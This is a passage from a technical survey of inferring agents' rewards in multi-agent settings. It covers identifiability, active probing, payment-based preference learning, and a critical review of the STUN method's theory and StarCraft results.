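| Intrinsic value t | Altruism ρ | Passes to a partner with g = 1 | Passes to a partner with g = 0 |
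|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 77% | 77% |
| 0 | 0.6 | 77% | 50% |
| 1.1 | −0.5 | 77% | 90% |

The observer can tell the three cooks apart by seeing them with a partner that gains nothing from onions. Seeing them with another partner with g = 1 would only give the same equation again. The observer must also infer g, which depends on the partner's own reward, so it must see the partner in more than one group too.

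Villin and Dimitrakakis prove a general version of this. With a single group, shaping leaves the intrinsic rewards ambiguous even if the observer knows everyone's altruism. New partners behave differently, which changes how an agent's actions affect later states and so removes some of the ambiguity. If the observer sees every agent in two groups, and the partners' behaviour differs enough to satisfy a rank condition, the observer can recover each altruism weight exactly and each intrinsic reward up to a constant. A change in the assumed altruism would have different effects in the two groups, so no single change to the intrinsic rewards could offset both effects. One extra agent is enough to form the groups. In a two-player game, for example, three agents make three pairs, and each agent appears in two.

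They developed two Bayesian methods. One computes the equilibrium for each candidate reward and calculates how probable the recordings would be under it. The other first infers which policies the agents are probably following, then assigns higher probability to rewards under which each policy is close to a Boltzmann-rational response to the others. The second method doesn't require computing equilibria or assuming that the agents have reached one.

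The main test used random games with three players, 512 states and five actions. Four agents could form four different groups of three, and every method received 200 recordings in total. The table gives the error in the estimated altruism weights, scaled so that random guessing scores 1.

| Method | Four groups | One group |
|---|---|---|
| Infer policies, then rewards | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Compute equilibria | 0.040 | 0.059 |
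| MAMQL | not tested | 0.855 |
| MA-AIRL | not tested | 3.313 |

Varied groups cut the policy-based method's error by a factor of about 15. With one group, the equilibrium method did surprisingly well, perhaps because its prior, centred on zero, suited games in which most actions earned nothing. The equilibrium method was less robust in four-player games. MAMQL and MA-AIRL had data from only one group, so the fair comparison is with the right-hand column.

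In a small kitchen based on Overcooked, three slightly antisocial cooks worked in pairs. One valued delivering soup, one valued cooking, and one valued both. The researchers inferred the rewards, then replaced one cook in each pair with an agent whose altruism weight they set from −8 to 8. They measured how much the remaining cook's results differed from what it would get with an agent that knew the true rewards.

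| Method | Error in altruism weights | Error in the remaining cook's results |
|---|---|---|
| Infer policies, then rewards, from three pairs | 0.008 | 0.025 |
| The same, from one pair | 0.076 | 0.330 |
| MAMQL, from one pair | 0.080 | 0.450 |
| Copy the recorded policy | n/a | 0.548 |

With the rewards that MAMQL inferred, raising the agent's altruism weight didn't help the other cook and sometimes harmed it, because the agent put more weight on rewards that differed from the other cook's real ones.

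All the agents in these tests were simulated and followed the assumed reward model. They knew each other's intrinsic rewards, and all had the same λ. The shared λ puts everyone's reward on one scale. Without it, if the partner's reward were half as large, ρ would have to be twice as large to produce the same behaviour. The model also assumes that altruism doesn't depend on the partner, which is doubtful for people. Suppose a cook has no feelings about passing onions, has ρ = 0.6 towards a friend with g = 1, and has ρ = 0 towards a stranger with g = 0.5. An observer that assumes a single ρ will infer ρ = 1.2 and t = −0.6, and wrongly conclude that the cook is very altruistic and dislikes the work.

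### How much a list of components settles

Assuming that the reward is a weighted combination of a few known components removes much of this ambiguity. The assumption can rule out constants, shaping terms and private dislikes, because no choice of weights produces them. It can also reduce the number of patterns of rival behaviour needed to infer the reward. With ten states and three rivals that each enter or stay out, Liu and Lin's formula requires nine patterns for unrestricted payoffs, but three are enough if only the number of active rivals matters and each has the same effect.

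The rank condition can't show that the list is right. For the earlier teammate that dislikes using ammunition, an observer with only safety and damage on its list gets a unique but wrong answer, b = 0.65.

A second situation can reveal the mistake. If the enemy puts on armour, this teammate attacks 35% of the time, while an observer that believes b = 0.65 expects 41%. Fitting the armoured rounds alone gives b = 0.56. No single b fits both situations, which suggests that the observer's model is missing something, but the observer would need about 300 armoured rounds to tell 35% from 41% with reasonable confidence.

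Each new component adds a weight, which needs another independent equation, so adding every plausible component isn't a solution. Liao and colleagues note that a longer list of components can describe more rewards but is more likely to fail the rank condition.

Even a correct list can mislead if the agent attends to some components more than others. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) models people whose demonstrations neglect certain features by giving each feature its own rationality parameter. If that parameter is close to zero, behaviour reveals almost nothing about the feature's weight. A person who cares about a fragile vase but forgets it while demonstrating a task will seem not to care about it.

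### Errors that change the observer's best response

Whether an ambiguity matters depends on what the observer wants. If the observer pursues only its own reward and the rules stay the same, it needs to know how the teammate will respond to each way it might play. All the altered rewards in the opening table predict the same responses, with λ adjusted for the doubled one, so confusing them does not lower this observer's reward. But confusing rewards that predict the same responses only at the observer's current attack rate can lower its reward once it changes how it plays.

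An observer that wants to help the teammate needs to know more. The table shows the teammate's average reward per round in the joint-attack game when the observer always attacks and when it always guards.

| Teammate's reward | Observer attacks | Observer guards | Better for the teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.66 | 0.12 | Attack |
| Plus 1 everywhere | 1.66 | 1.12 | Attack |
| Doubled, with λ = 1 | 1.32 | 0.24 | Attack |
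| Minus 1 when the observer attacks | −0.34 | 0.12 | Guard |

The nonstrategic term reverses the answer, although the teammate behaves identically in every row. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) shows that, in general, such terms don't change a game's equilibria but strongly affect how good those equilibria are for the players. STUN's observer tries to maximise its partners' reward, and it relies on the list of components to determine such terms. In StarCraft, the health component covers all friendly units, so STUN assumes that a partner that protects its own units values the observer's units equally, even though the partner's behaviour may not show this.

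The scale of the teammate's reward matters once the observer weighs it against its own. Suppose attacking costs the observer 0.7 per round. Under the original reward, attacking gives the pair a total of −0.04 and guarding gives 0.12, so guarding is better. Under the doubled reward, the totals are 0.62 and 0.24, so attacking is better. If λ is unknown, the observer can't tell from behaviour alone which of the two rewards the teammate has.

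Shaping terms can cause prediction errors when the observer changes the environment. Suppose the observer could block the road so that only half of the teammate's attempts to reach the front succeed. The shaped reward from the earlier example would still give 0.9 for every attempt, but only half of the attempts would lead to the later losses that cancelled it. The shaped reward would therefore overvalue each attempt by 0.45 on average, and the observer would overestimate how often the teammate would keep trying.

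*Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (Kusaka, Kudo et al., 2026) studies this problem for a leader that adjusts the environment while a follower adapts to it. To choose its next adjustment, the leader must predict how the follower's best policy will change, and that prediction depends on the value the follower places on each state. Shaping changes those values by an arbitrary amount, so it biases the leader's adjustments even when the inferred reward perfectly reproduces the follower's present behaviour. Adding a constant to the reward does not cause this bias. The paper proves that, for rewards that are weighted sums of known components, the bias cancels if the leader combines estimates from sufficiently different environments.

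## Choosing interactions that reveal more

An observer can often put another agent in a different situation by changing its own behaviour. If it always behaves the same way, it sees only how the other agent responds to that behaviour. An observer that always guards, for example, will never see what its teammate does with a partner that joins in an attack.

*Interactive Agent Modeling by Learning to Probe* (2018) was an early test of deliberate probing. A learner first trained to interact with another agent, the demonstrator, in ways that improved the learner's model of it. The learner then used the model to help the demonstrator with a construction task, receiving a reward of 1 when the task was complete and a penalty of 0.05 for each step the demonstrator took. It did better with this model than with no model or with one learned by passive watching, as in *Machine Theory of Mind*.

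### Why one fixed interaction may not be enough

Suppose the observer earns a reward of 1 whenever its teammate attacks, whatever the observer does. The teammate may be a copier, which prefers to do what the observer does, or a contrarian, which prefers to do the opposite. The table gives the teammate's rewards.

| Observer's action | Copier attacks | Copier guards | Contrarian attacks | Contrarian guards |
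|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Guard | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

If the observer attacks in half of the rounds, both actions are worth 0.5 on average to either teammate. Both teammates then attack half the time, so the observer can't tell them apart however many rounds it watches. It needs to know which one it has because they respond differently to what it does. With λ = 2, the copier attacks 73% of the time if the observer always attacks and 27% if it always guards, while the contrarian does the reverse. The observer loses 0.46 per round if it guesses wrong, and 0.23 per round with either teammate if it keeps attacking half the time instead of guessing.

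In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Antoine Bergerault, Cyrille Kone and Giorgia Ramponi use an example of this kind to prove a general lemma. For any fixed policy the observer uses, there are two rewards that produce identical responses to it but under which the observer should use different policies. So however many of those responses the observer sees, no method can guarantee, with probability above one half, that the observer's loss will stay below a threshold that depends only on λ and is about 0.13 at λ = 2.

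The rank condition implied that a fixed interaction can leave the weights undetermined. The lemma adds that the observer may need the missing information to choose its own policy. The lemma describes the worst case, and a fixed policy is often good enough. An observer that attacks 75% of the time could tell the copier from the contrarian, because the copier would attack 62% of the time and the contrarian 38%. But it could not then tell some other pair of rewards apart.

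The observer can quickly solve this problem by changing its own behaviour. If it attacks in every round, each attack by the teammate multiplies the odds that the teammate is a copier by 2.7, and each guard divides them by 2.7. After ten rounds, seven attacks and three guards give odds of about 55 to 1.

### Committing to informative policies

Bergerault and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm for Stackelberg games, in which one player, the leader, commits to a policy and the other, the follower, responds to it. The observer is the leader. It knows λ and how the reward components depend on both players' actions, and the follower makes a Boltzmann-rational choice in response to the current policy. The observer repeats four steps:

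1. Commit to a policy μ, such as attacking 75% of the time.
2. Observe the follower's action.
3. Re-estimate the reward weights by maximum likelihood. This means finding the B that makes all the follower's actions so far most probable, given the policy the observer had committed to each time.
4. Calculate how much information each possible policy would yield if the estimate were correct, and commit to the most informative one next.

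After the last round, the observer works out the best policy to play against a follower with the estimated weights.

Step 4 uses the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the probabilities of the follower's actions depend on B:

I_μ(B) = λ² · Cov[ψ_μ(a)]

Here ψ_μ(a) lists how much of each reward component the follower can expect from action a when the leader plays μ, and Cov is the covariance over the follower's choices. The observer picks the μ with the largest value of

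Trace(G⁻¹ · I_μ(B))

where G is the total information from earlier rounds. Multiplying by the inverse of G favours policies that reveal combinations of weights about which the observer still knows little.

In the joint-attack game, the only unknown is b. If the observer guards, the teammate gets 1 − b for guarding and 0 for attacking. If the observer attacks, the teammate gets 1 − b for guarding and b for attacking, so a change in b changes the difference between the two rewards by twice as much. At an estimate of b = 0.5 and λ = 2, the observer learns about five times as much about b from a round in which it attacks as from one in which it guards.

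The researchers prove that, with d weights and K rounds, the observer's loss is with high probability at most of order d/√K, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The loss is how much less reward the observer's final policy earns than the best possible policy. They also prove that in some games no way of choosing policies can achieve a loss below order √(d/K). Halving the loss therefore takes about four times as many rounds. The effect of the number of weights is less certain, since the two bounds differ by a factor of ten when d = 100.

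The upper bound also requires a warm-up phase with policies the observer works out in advance. The number of warm-up rounds grows with exp(2λS), where S is the largest possible length of the weight vector. For S = 1, this factor is 55 at λ = 2 and about 485 million at λ = 10, so the guarantee has little practical value for a very consistent follower. In the main experiment, however, the method worked about as well without a warm-up as with one of 50 rounds.

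In one synthetic test game, only one of the leader's actions affected the follower's reward. The algorithm soon found this action and learned the weight, while observers that picked policies at random learned slowly. The gap widened as the researchers added uninformative actions. Because the follower responds to the leader's policy as a whole, using the informative action now and then reveals very little. Committing to use it every time yields about 42 times as much information as committing to use it 10% of the time.

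The main experiment simulated rangers and poachers in Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, using a benchmark based on recorded elephant movements. The rangers chose among 23 patrol schedules and the poachers among 23 locations. The poachers' reward increased with the value of a location and decreased when patrols covered valuable locations. The strongest comparison method learned from poachers' responses to rangers who already had the best policy. After 1,600 poacher actions, the active method did about as well on the rangers' original objective without needing these expert rangers. Its advantage was clearer when the researchers gave the rangers new priorities and reused the inferred reward to plan patrols. This is what one would expect if varied patrols reveal more about the poachers. The simulated poachers chose locations exactly as the algorithm assumes, but real poachers may not.

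### Paying agents to reveal their preferences

A committed leader learns from a follower that responds only to the current policy, but a learning agent also responds to the past. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) consider an observer that doesn't play but can pay agents for taking particular actions. They assume only that the agents are no-regret learners.

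An observer can raise the payment for the less attractive action until the agent switches. In the basic running example, a teammate with b = 0.8 earns 0.6 more from Attack than from Guard, so it should switch when the payment for guarding passes 0.6. But earlier payments can distort the result. Suppose the observer pays 1 per guard for 100 rounds and then stops, and the teammate favours whichever action would have earned more in total so far. Guard would have earned 120 and Attack 80, so the teammate will keep guarding for another 67 rounds, and the observer may wrongly conclude that it prefers to guard.

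Zhang, Chen and colleagues instead adjust the payments to make the agent indifferent:

1. Start by offering a payment of 1 for every action.
2. After each round, lower the payment for the action the agent took and raise the others, so that the payments still average 1 and stay between 0 and 2.
3. At the end, average the payments for each action over all rounds. The lower an action's average payment, the more the agent values it.

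This amounts to a zero-sum game in which the agent tries to maximise its reward plus payments and the observer tries to minimise that total. The observer does best by making every action equally attractive. In the example, the average payments approach 0.7 for Attack and 1.3 for Guard, which brings the total for each action to 1.5. The difference of 0.6 between the two payments gives b = 0.8.

An observer can't always learn how strongly a no-regret learner prefers one action to another just by watching, but it can by offering payments. A teammate that kept attacking while the payment for guarding rose would build up regret. To learn the differences between actions to within ε, the observer needs a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε², and no method can improve on this rate. Payments still can't reveal nonstrategic terms, because the agent's own choice doesn't affect them.

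With several agents, the observer also needs to send signals. It tells all but one of them which action to take, pays them enough to comply, and uses the single-agent method on the remaining one. It repeats this for each agent and every combination of the other agents' actions. Ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions, so the method suits small games.

In *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, Yorulmaz and Başar (2026) extend learning through payments to games with several moves and private information, such as poker. Their mediator observes only how each game actually went. They return to the search for the payment at which a player switches, but give the player a new context for each test. A context is a label, such as the name of a new game. They assume the player learns separately under each label, so earlier payments don't affect later tests.

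For the teammate with b = 0.8, the mediator initially knows only that the advantage of Attack over Guard lies between 0 and 1. It tests payments of 0.25 and 0.75 for guarding. If the teammate's regret after n rounds is at most √n, each test lasts 256 rounds. The teammate mostly attacks at 0.25 and mostly guards at 0.75. After allowing for mistakes during learning, the mediator narrows the range to between 0.17 and 0.83, then tests two payments within it. One test in each pair may be inconclusive because its payment is too close to the true advantage, but the researchers prove that the two tests can't both be inconclusive.

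In a game with several moves, the mediator pays the other players to follow a prescribed plan while it tests one player at one decision point. A recording doesn't show what the others would have done in parts of the game they never reached, and the tested player may do worse if the others depart from the plan there. The mediator therefore promises the tested player a larger payment whenever someone else departs from the plan. The mediator learns how much more the tested player expects to earn from one action than from another, given what that player knows at that point.

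The mediator needs to see less than in the earlier method but needs more control. It must know the rules and the odds of chance events, and be able to pay every player and make them treat each context as new. That last requirement is doubtful for people, who remember recent payments. The method is also slow. If a decision point comes up in only 10% of games, the bound on the number of games is 100 times higher. Even Kuhn poker, a three-card game, has 4,096 combinations of complete plans to test. Yorulmaz and Başar's experiments measure how well the mediator steers players, not how accurately it learns their rewards.

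### Learning a reward while pursuing one's own

Most observers can neither pay other agents nor announce a policy for them to respond to. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that simply plays alongside an expert with a hidden reward. Earlier work on such interaction assumed that the two had identical or opposite rewards. Mao and colleagues allow any relationship between the rewards, such as those of a car and a pedestrian that both need to avoid a collision but have different destinations.

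Their method, BISIRL, has an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, the learner plays its current policy with the expert, records the expert's responses and finds the reward that makes them most probable. In the outer loop, it changes its own policy to earn more of its own reward. The gradient for this change has two parts:

direct effect on the learner's reward − effect through the new estimate of the expert's reward

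The second part arises because a new policy draws different responses from the expert. Those responses change the estimate, which changes the learner's best policy. Calculating this part exactly takes a lot of computation, so the researchers approximate it by shifting all the parameters slightly in a random direction, then in the opposite direction, and comparing the results.

BISIRL was tested in four simulated environments. The table shows the learner's total reward when both agents follow policies trained on the inferred rewards. The best result is the one closest to the value in the first column, where both rewards are known.

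| Environment | Both rewards known | BISIRL | Assumes a shared reward | Learns from initial recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving an adversary | 5.03 | 4.84 | 7.59 | 13.09 |
| StarCraft battle | 19.01 | 18.87 | 18.94 | 17.56 |
| Human and robot navigation | −20.22 | −21.09 | −54.20 | −101.45 |
| Security | −16.96 | −17.38 | −21.68 | −20.13 |

BISIRL came within 5% of the first column in every environment. The last method, which used only recordings of the expert responding to the learner's initial behaviour, did badly in most environments. Its high score in the first row is misleading because the inferred reward produced a weak adversary, which earned −22.19 instead of −18.91, and the learner benefited.

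BISIRL chooses its policy to earn reward, and its observations vary only because the policy changes during learning. If the policy settles early, the observations stop varying and the lemma of Bergerault and colleagues applies again. Mao and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient of the outer loop shrinks in proportion to 1/√K over K iterations, so the search settles, but this doesn't guarantee that the inferred reward is correct.

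STUN probes even less, although its developers call its inference "active". Its estimator uses whatever trajectories it receives, and the observer doesn't choose actions to make them more informative. The observer's behaviour does change as its estimate changes, which may provide some variety by accident.

### The cost of probing

Bergerault and colleagues score only the policy that the leader adopts at the end, so their bounds leave out any reward it gives up while learning. In their synthetic game, for example, the uninformative actions always earn the leader 0.75. The informative one earns 0.88 on average if the follower's weight is 1, as it was in the test, but only 0.50 if the weight is 0. A leader that thinks the two weights equally likely will expect only 0.69 from the informative action, so it will never try that action if it considers just the next round.

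Twenty rounds with the informative action would almost always reveal whether the weight is 0 or 1. Over those rounds, the leader loses 5 units if the weight is 0 and gains 2.6 if it is 1, an average loss of 1.2. After that, the leader gains 0.13 per round if the weight is 1 and nothing otherwise. The experiment is therefore worthwhile only if the game continues for about 18 more rounds. An observer that interacts with a partner only briefly may do better to act on a rough estimate.

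Payments have a more visible cost. In the single-agent method of Zhang, Chen and colleagues, the observer pays about 1 per round, which is as much as the agent could earn from the game itself. They prove that in some games, any method's total payment must grow in proportion to the number of rounds needed to learn. Yorulmaz and Başar let the mediator begin steering players while it is still learning. Their bound on its average payment shrinks as T^(−1/8), where T is the number of rounds, so halving the bound takes 256 times as many rounds.

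Probing can also harm the partner. In the joint-attack game, a teammate with b = 0.8 and λ = 2 loses an average of 0.54 in each round that the observer guards instead of attacking, just to see what happens. This is a direct loss for an observer that is trying to help, and a similar experiment on a road could cause an accident.

If the partner learns from the observer's behaviour, a probe can also change what the observer is measuring. Suppose the observer has attacked in 25 of 100 rounds and then attacks 20 times in a row as a test. A teammate that judges the observer by its whole record will expect it to attack only 37.5% of the time. With b = 0.8, the teammate will then attack in 55% of rounds. An observer that assumes the teammate has already adjusted to the new policy will infer b = 0.55. Waiting for the teammate to adjust could prevent this error, but it would lengthen the test and sacrifice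 more reward.

The effect may also outlast the test. If each player responds to the other's last action, a single guard by the observer can interrupt a run of joint attacks. The teammate guards in the next round, and the observer has to attack alone to get it to attack again. Fresh contexts are meant to prevent such after-effects, but an ordinary teammate or opponent has no reason to forget what the observer did. An opponent that notices the test may even misrepresent its reward.

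## Using the inferred style to coordinate

An observer that has estimated a teammate's reward weights can feed them directly into its reward-conditioned policy. If it revises the estimate during a match, it can act on the new one at the next step without further training.

The kernel density method produces a whole posterior, but the policy takes only one set of weights, so in STUN, Zhang and colleagues use the posterior mean. In the running example, an observer that has seen four attacks and one guard would therefore act as it learned to with a teammate at b = 0.71, although it had considered only the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

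If the reward isn't a weighted sum, they average the rewards instead of the weights, then look for weights that produce the average reward. Suppose a unit of damage is worth b² to the teammate, and b is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The average reward is 0.5 per unit, which corresponds to b = 0.71 rather than the average weight of 0.5. Sometimes no set of weights produces the average reward, so a small neural network finds the closest match.

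### The argument for an unbiased estimate

The choice of the mean rests on a theoretical argument. Zhang and colleagues maintain that an unbiased estimate, meaning one that is correct on average, guarantees that the observer will learn the best policy, and that the most probable value does not. Their proof concerns Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the value of every action:

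Q(s,a) ← (1 − α_t) · Q(s,a) + α_t · [R_B̃(s,a) + γ · max Q(s′,a′)]

Here R_B̃ is the reward according to the estimated weights B̃, α_t is the step size at update t, and the maximum is over the next action a′. The step sizes must sum to infinity and their squares must have a finite sum, as with α_t = 1/t. Errors in the estimated reward then cancel out over many updates, and Q converges to the values it would have with the true reward.

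The case with no future rewards (γ = 0) shows why. If α_t = 1/t, Q is the average of all the reward estimates so far. If an action is worth 0.7 and the estimates are 0.55 half the time and 0.85 the other half, Q settles at 0.7.

STUN doesn't learn in this way when it meets a partner. Its policy finished training earlier, on rewards that the designers knew exactly, and now acts on the current estimate, so errors in that estimate have no chance to cancel out.

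A small coordination game shows how this can reduce the observer's reward. Two agents each go left, right or to the centre, and they earn a reward only if they meet. Meeting on the left is worth 1 − b to both, meeting on the right is worth b, and meeting in the centre is worth 0.6 whatever b is. Suppose that in pre-training the observer and the surrogates learned to meet wherever the reward is highest. A partner with b = 0.7 goes right. An observer that estimates b at 0.85 also goes right and earns 0.7. An observer that estimates b at 0.55 goes to the centre, because 0.6 is more than 0.55, and earns nothing. If these two estimates are equally likely, the estimator is unbiased, but the observer earns only 0.35 on average.

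It is also doubtful that STUN's estimate is unbiased. The published argument relies on the consistency of the kernel density method, which doesn't guarantee an unbiased estimate from a finite record.

In the 2024 version of the work, Zhang and colleagues instead use the law of iterated expectations, by which the posterior mean, averaged over all the partners the observer might meet, equals the average of their true weights. They then treat B as the fixed weights of one particular partner, for whom this equality need not hold. With the three-value prior and five observed rounds, the posterior mean averages about 0.33 for teammates with b = 0.2, 0.50 for b = 0.5 and 0.67 for b = 0.8. The average over all three groups is correct, but the observer consistently underestimates how aggressive the aggressive teammates are. A Q-learner that received such estimates for a teammate with b = 0.8 would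 converge to the best policy for b = 0.67.

The proof also does not rule out using the most probable value. It shows that unbiased estimates are sufficient for learning the best policy, but not that they are necessary, as Zhang and colleagues also claim. For example, a reward estimate that is always twice the true reward is biased but leads to the same best policy. In the meeting game, when the partner goes right, the observer goes to the correct place with any estimate of b between 0.6 and 1.

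### When the mean is the wrong input

Suppose now that b is either 0 or 1, with equal probability. A partner with b = 0 goes left, where a meeting is worth 1, and a partner with b = 1 goes right. The observer acts on the posterior mean, 0.5, and goes to the centre because at b = 0.5 the centre is worth more than either side. It meets nobody there and earns 0.

| Observer goes | Reward if b = 0 | Reward if b = 1 | Average |
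|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Centre | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The most probable value does better here than the mean. The two values are tied, so the observer can pick either and earn 0.5 on average. The mean fails because it describes a nonexistent partner that would go to the centre.

In other cases the mean is the right value to use. Suppose the teammate in the running example cannot act, and the observer has to choose between Guard and Attack on its behalf. The posterior probability is 0.6 for b = 0.4 and 0.4 for b = 1. On average, Guard is worth 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.36 to the teammate and Attack is worth 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.64, so the observer should attack. It would do so if it used the mean of b, 0.64, but would guard if it used the most probable value, 0.4.

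In the second case, b affects only how much each outcome is worth, so with a weighted-sum reward the average value of any plan equals its value at the average weights. In the meeting game, b also affects what the partner does, and the partner's behaviour at the average weights is not the average of its possible behaviours. Teamwork is usually like the meeting game, because an observer estimates a partner's weights in order to predict what the partner will do.

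An observer could avoid the problem by acting on the whole posterior. It would choose the action with the highest value of

Σ_B P(B | record) · Q_B(o,a)

where Q_B(o,a) is the reward it can expect from action a with a partner whose weights are B. This gives 0.5 for left, 0.5 for right and 0 for the centre, as in the table, and it also gives the right answer for the teammate that is out of action. In a large game the observer could draw, say, 100 sets of weights from the posterior and average the values that a critic network learned during pre-training. Those values assume that the observer will act on the correct B from the next step onwards, so this method gives no credit to an action for revealing something about the partner. Designers could instead train a policy that takes the posterior itself as an input, which would let it learn when to find out more, but would take more training.

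This matters more the longer the uncertainty lasts. If the observer in the meeting game can see where its partner went, it knows b after one round and loses one round's reward to the mistake. If the evidence comes slowly, it keeps going to the centre while the posterior mean stays between 0.4 and 0.6. Once the posterior is narrow, the mean and the most probable value are nearly the same. STUN's StarCraft posteriors came from 300 observations and were concentrated around the true weights, so the team results below are weak evidence about which is better to use.

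### STUN's results with unfamiliar partners

In the StarCraft tests, unknown agents control some of a team's units and STUN controls the rest. The score is the reward the unknown agents are pursuing. On the map 3s_vs_5z, Zhang and colleagues paired STUN with 11 partners. Three had a conservative, balanced or aggressive style, three were half-and-half mixtures of two styles, and five came from standard training algorithms.

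They also paired each partner with eight other teammates. Three had a fixed style. The other five were multi-task agents, which had trained with randomly drawn reward weights to prepare them for all kinds of partners but did not infer the weights during play. The last two columns of the table show the best score that any fixed-style or multi-task agent achieved with that partner.

| Partner | STUN | Best fixed style | Best multi-task agent |
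|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 1.10 | 1.04 | 0.88 |
| Balanced | 2.38 | 2.36 | 1.99 |
| Aggressive | 3.73 | 3.88 | 3.08 |
| Conservative and balanced | 1.98 | 1.21 | 1.13 |
| Conservative and aggressive | 2.21 | 1.87 | 1.73 |
| Balanced and aggressive | 2.96 | 2.68 | 1.89 |
| MAPPO | 2.43 | 2.08 | 2.11 |
| IPPO | 2.25 | 2.22 | 2.22 |
| COMA | 2.12 | 1.95 | 2.18 |
| MAA2C | 2.22 | 2.05 | 2.13 |
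| IA2C | 2.08 | 1.89 | 1.97 |

STUN averaged 2.31, compared with 2.07 for the best single fixed style, the aggressive one, and 1.80 for the best single multi-task agent. Two partners did better with another agent than with STUN: the aggressive partner with an aggressive teammate, and the COMA partner with the multi-task agent trained with the same algorithm.

STUN did better than choosing the best of the eight other teammates for each partner, which would have averaged 2.15. Most of that lead comes from the three partners that mix two styles, where STUN averaged 2.38 and the best choice 1.92. With the other eight partners, the averages were 2.29 and 2.24. This pattern is hard to explain, because a mixture of two styles doesn't correspond to a single set of reward weights. Playing as a balanced teammate doesn't explain it either, since that teammate scored only 1.36 with the mixture of conservative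 and aggressive play.

The table gives no margins of error, so its small differences call for caution. STUN slightly outscored the conservative teammate when each was paired with a conservative partner, and the balanced teammate when each was paired with a balanced one. An agent that has to infer its partner's style shouldn't beat one trained for exactly that style, unless the training runs differed in quality or the gaps are noise.

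The text accompanying the table reports eight partners and a normalised score of 99.2 out of 100, but the table has 11 partners and a score of 98.9. The text's figures match the 2024 version, which lacked the mixtures. The calculation also seems to have changed. The text's method gives the best teammate for each partner 100 points and averages the scores, which would give STUN 99.4 with 11 partners. The table's 98.9 instead matches STUN's average divided by the average of the best scores. In both calculations, 100 represents the best of the nine agents tested, not the best possible play.

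Zhang and colleagues report averages over eight partners on five more maps.

| Map | STUN | Best single fixed style | Best single multi-task agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5m_vs_6m | 3.52 | 2.90 | 2.81 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 3.95 | 3.85 | 3.60 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 5.80 | 5.13 | 3.34 |
| corridor | 2.53 | 1.89 | 1.96 |
| MMM2 | 4.17 | 3.64 | 2.77 |

STUN had the highest average on every map, though another teammate scored higher in 7 of the 40 pairings, 4 of them on 6h_vs_8z. Its large lead over the multi-task agents on 27m_vs_30m is partly due to weak competition, since four of those five averaged only about 1.

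These averages give more influence to aggressive partners. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the health and damage components are on different scales, and on 3s_vs_5z STUN scored more than three times as much with the aggressive partner as with the conservative one. A teammate that is good at fighting therefore gets a high average even if it serves cautious partners badly. Zhang and colleagues also note that the health reward is always larger at the start of a battle and the damage reward only appears later, so the two components may not separate the styles in every situation.

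### Removing parts of the method

In the predator-prey environment, STUN's agents responded to the estimate as intended. As their partners shifted from avoiding predators to exploring more greedily, STUN's agents did the same, earning less of the safety reward and more of the greed reward.

Zhang and colleagues then tested two versions of the method, each with one part removed. In one, the agents acted on fixed reward weights instead of inferring anything. In the other, they inferred the reward but used it for additional reinforcement learning instead of using the ready-made policy. Both versions did clearly worse than the full method. The second result is awkward for the theory, because the theorem covers learning from an inferred reward but not using a ready-made policy, which worked better.

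However, it is not entirely certain what the comparison removed. An appendix to the 2024 version appears to describe the same experiments, but as a test of pre-training. In that account, Zhang and colleagues replaced the surrogates with partners of a fixed style or of random styles, and training no longer gave satisfactory results. If that account is right, the experiments support the use of surrogates but show little about inference during play.

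### Partners whose weights change

A separate test measured how quickly STUN adapts. The partners drew new reward weights every 20 epochs of 25 steps each. STUN kept a queue of 300 observations of its partners and used it to re-estimate their weights at the start of each epoch. The team's reward fell whenever the weights changed and recovered within 5 to 10 epochs, a quarter to half of the time until the next change.

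The queue explains much of the delay. If each step adds one observation, replacing the whole queue takes 12 epochs, and between 42% and 83% of it is new when the team has recovered. Until the queue is fully replaced, it mixes observations of two styles. If a teammate's b jumps from 0.2 to 0.8, a half-replaced queue will contain attacks in about half of the rounds, and the estimate will be near 0.5, a weight the teammate never had. Playing for b = 0.5 is a tolerable compromise in most games, but in the meeting game it would mean waiting in the centre.

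The partners in this test were surrogates like those used in training, so the result may not hold for partners that learned in some other way.

### The missing comparison

Zhang and colleagues excluded algorithms that need to know the reward during play, and compared STUN mainly with fixed-style and multi-task agents. They did not test it against methods that adapt to a partner without estimating its reward, such as LIAM or hidden-utility self-play; CooT and TALENTS appeared later. Those methods normally train with a known team reward, but researchers could train them on the same sampled rewards as STUN. The most useful comparison would be with an agent that remembers its partner's behaviour but does not explicitly estimate B. If this agent matched STUN, STUN's gain over the multi-task agents would come from adapting to the partner, and the inferred weights would not be essential.

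### Predicting the next move

Lee and Kwon put the inferred weights to a different use. Their observer, a car on a shared road, pursues its own reward and needs other drivers' weights only to predict what they will do. After it has inferred the character of each driver it can see, it repeats four steps:

1. Feed each neighbour's observation and inferred character into the multi-character policy, which gives that neighbour's probable next action.
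2. Simulate what the observer would see next if every neighbour took the predicted action and the observer did nothing.
3. Feed this simulated observation, together with the observer's own character, into the same policy.
4. Carry out the action that the policy returns.

The observer therefore chooses its action as though the others had already moved. This requires calculating the next observation from their predicted actions, which is easy for cars whose positions and speeds it knows.

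One of the reward terms in the driving task shows how a prediction can change a decision. It penalises a driver for leaving too little room for the car behind:

min[0, 1 − (safe distance / gap)²]

Suppose the safe distance is 10 metres, and the observer is considering moving in front of a car that is 12 metres behind it in the next lane. The present gap carries no penalty. If the other driver cares mostly about speed and will close the gap to 8 metres, the penalty is 1 − (10/8)² = −0.56, multiplied by the observer's weight on this term. An observer that predicts this has a reason to stay in its lane. If the driver is cautious and will drop back to 16 metres, the observer can change lanes.

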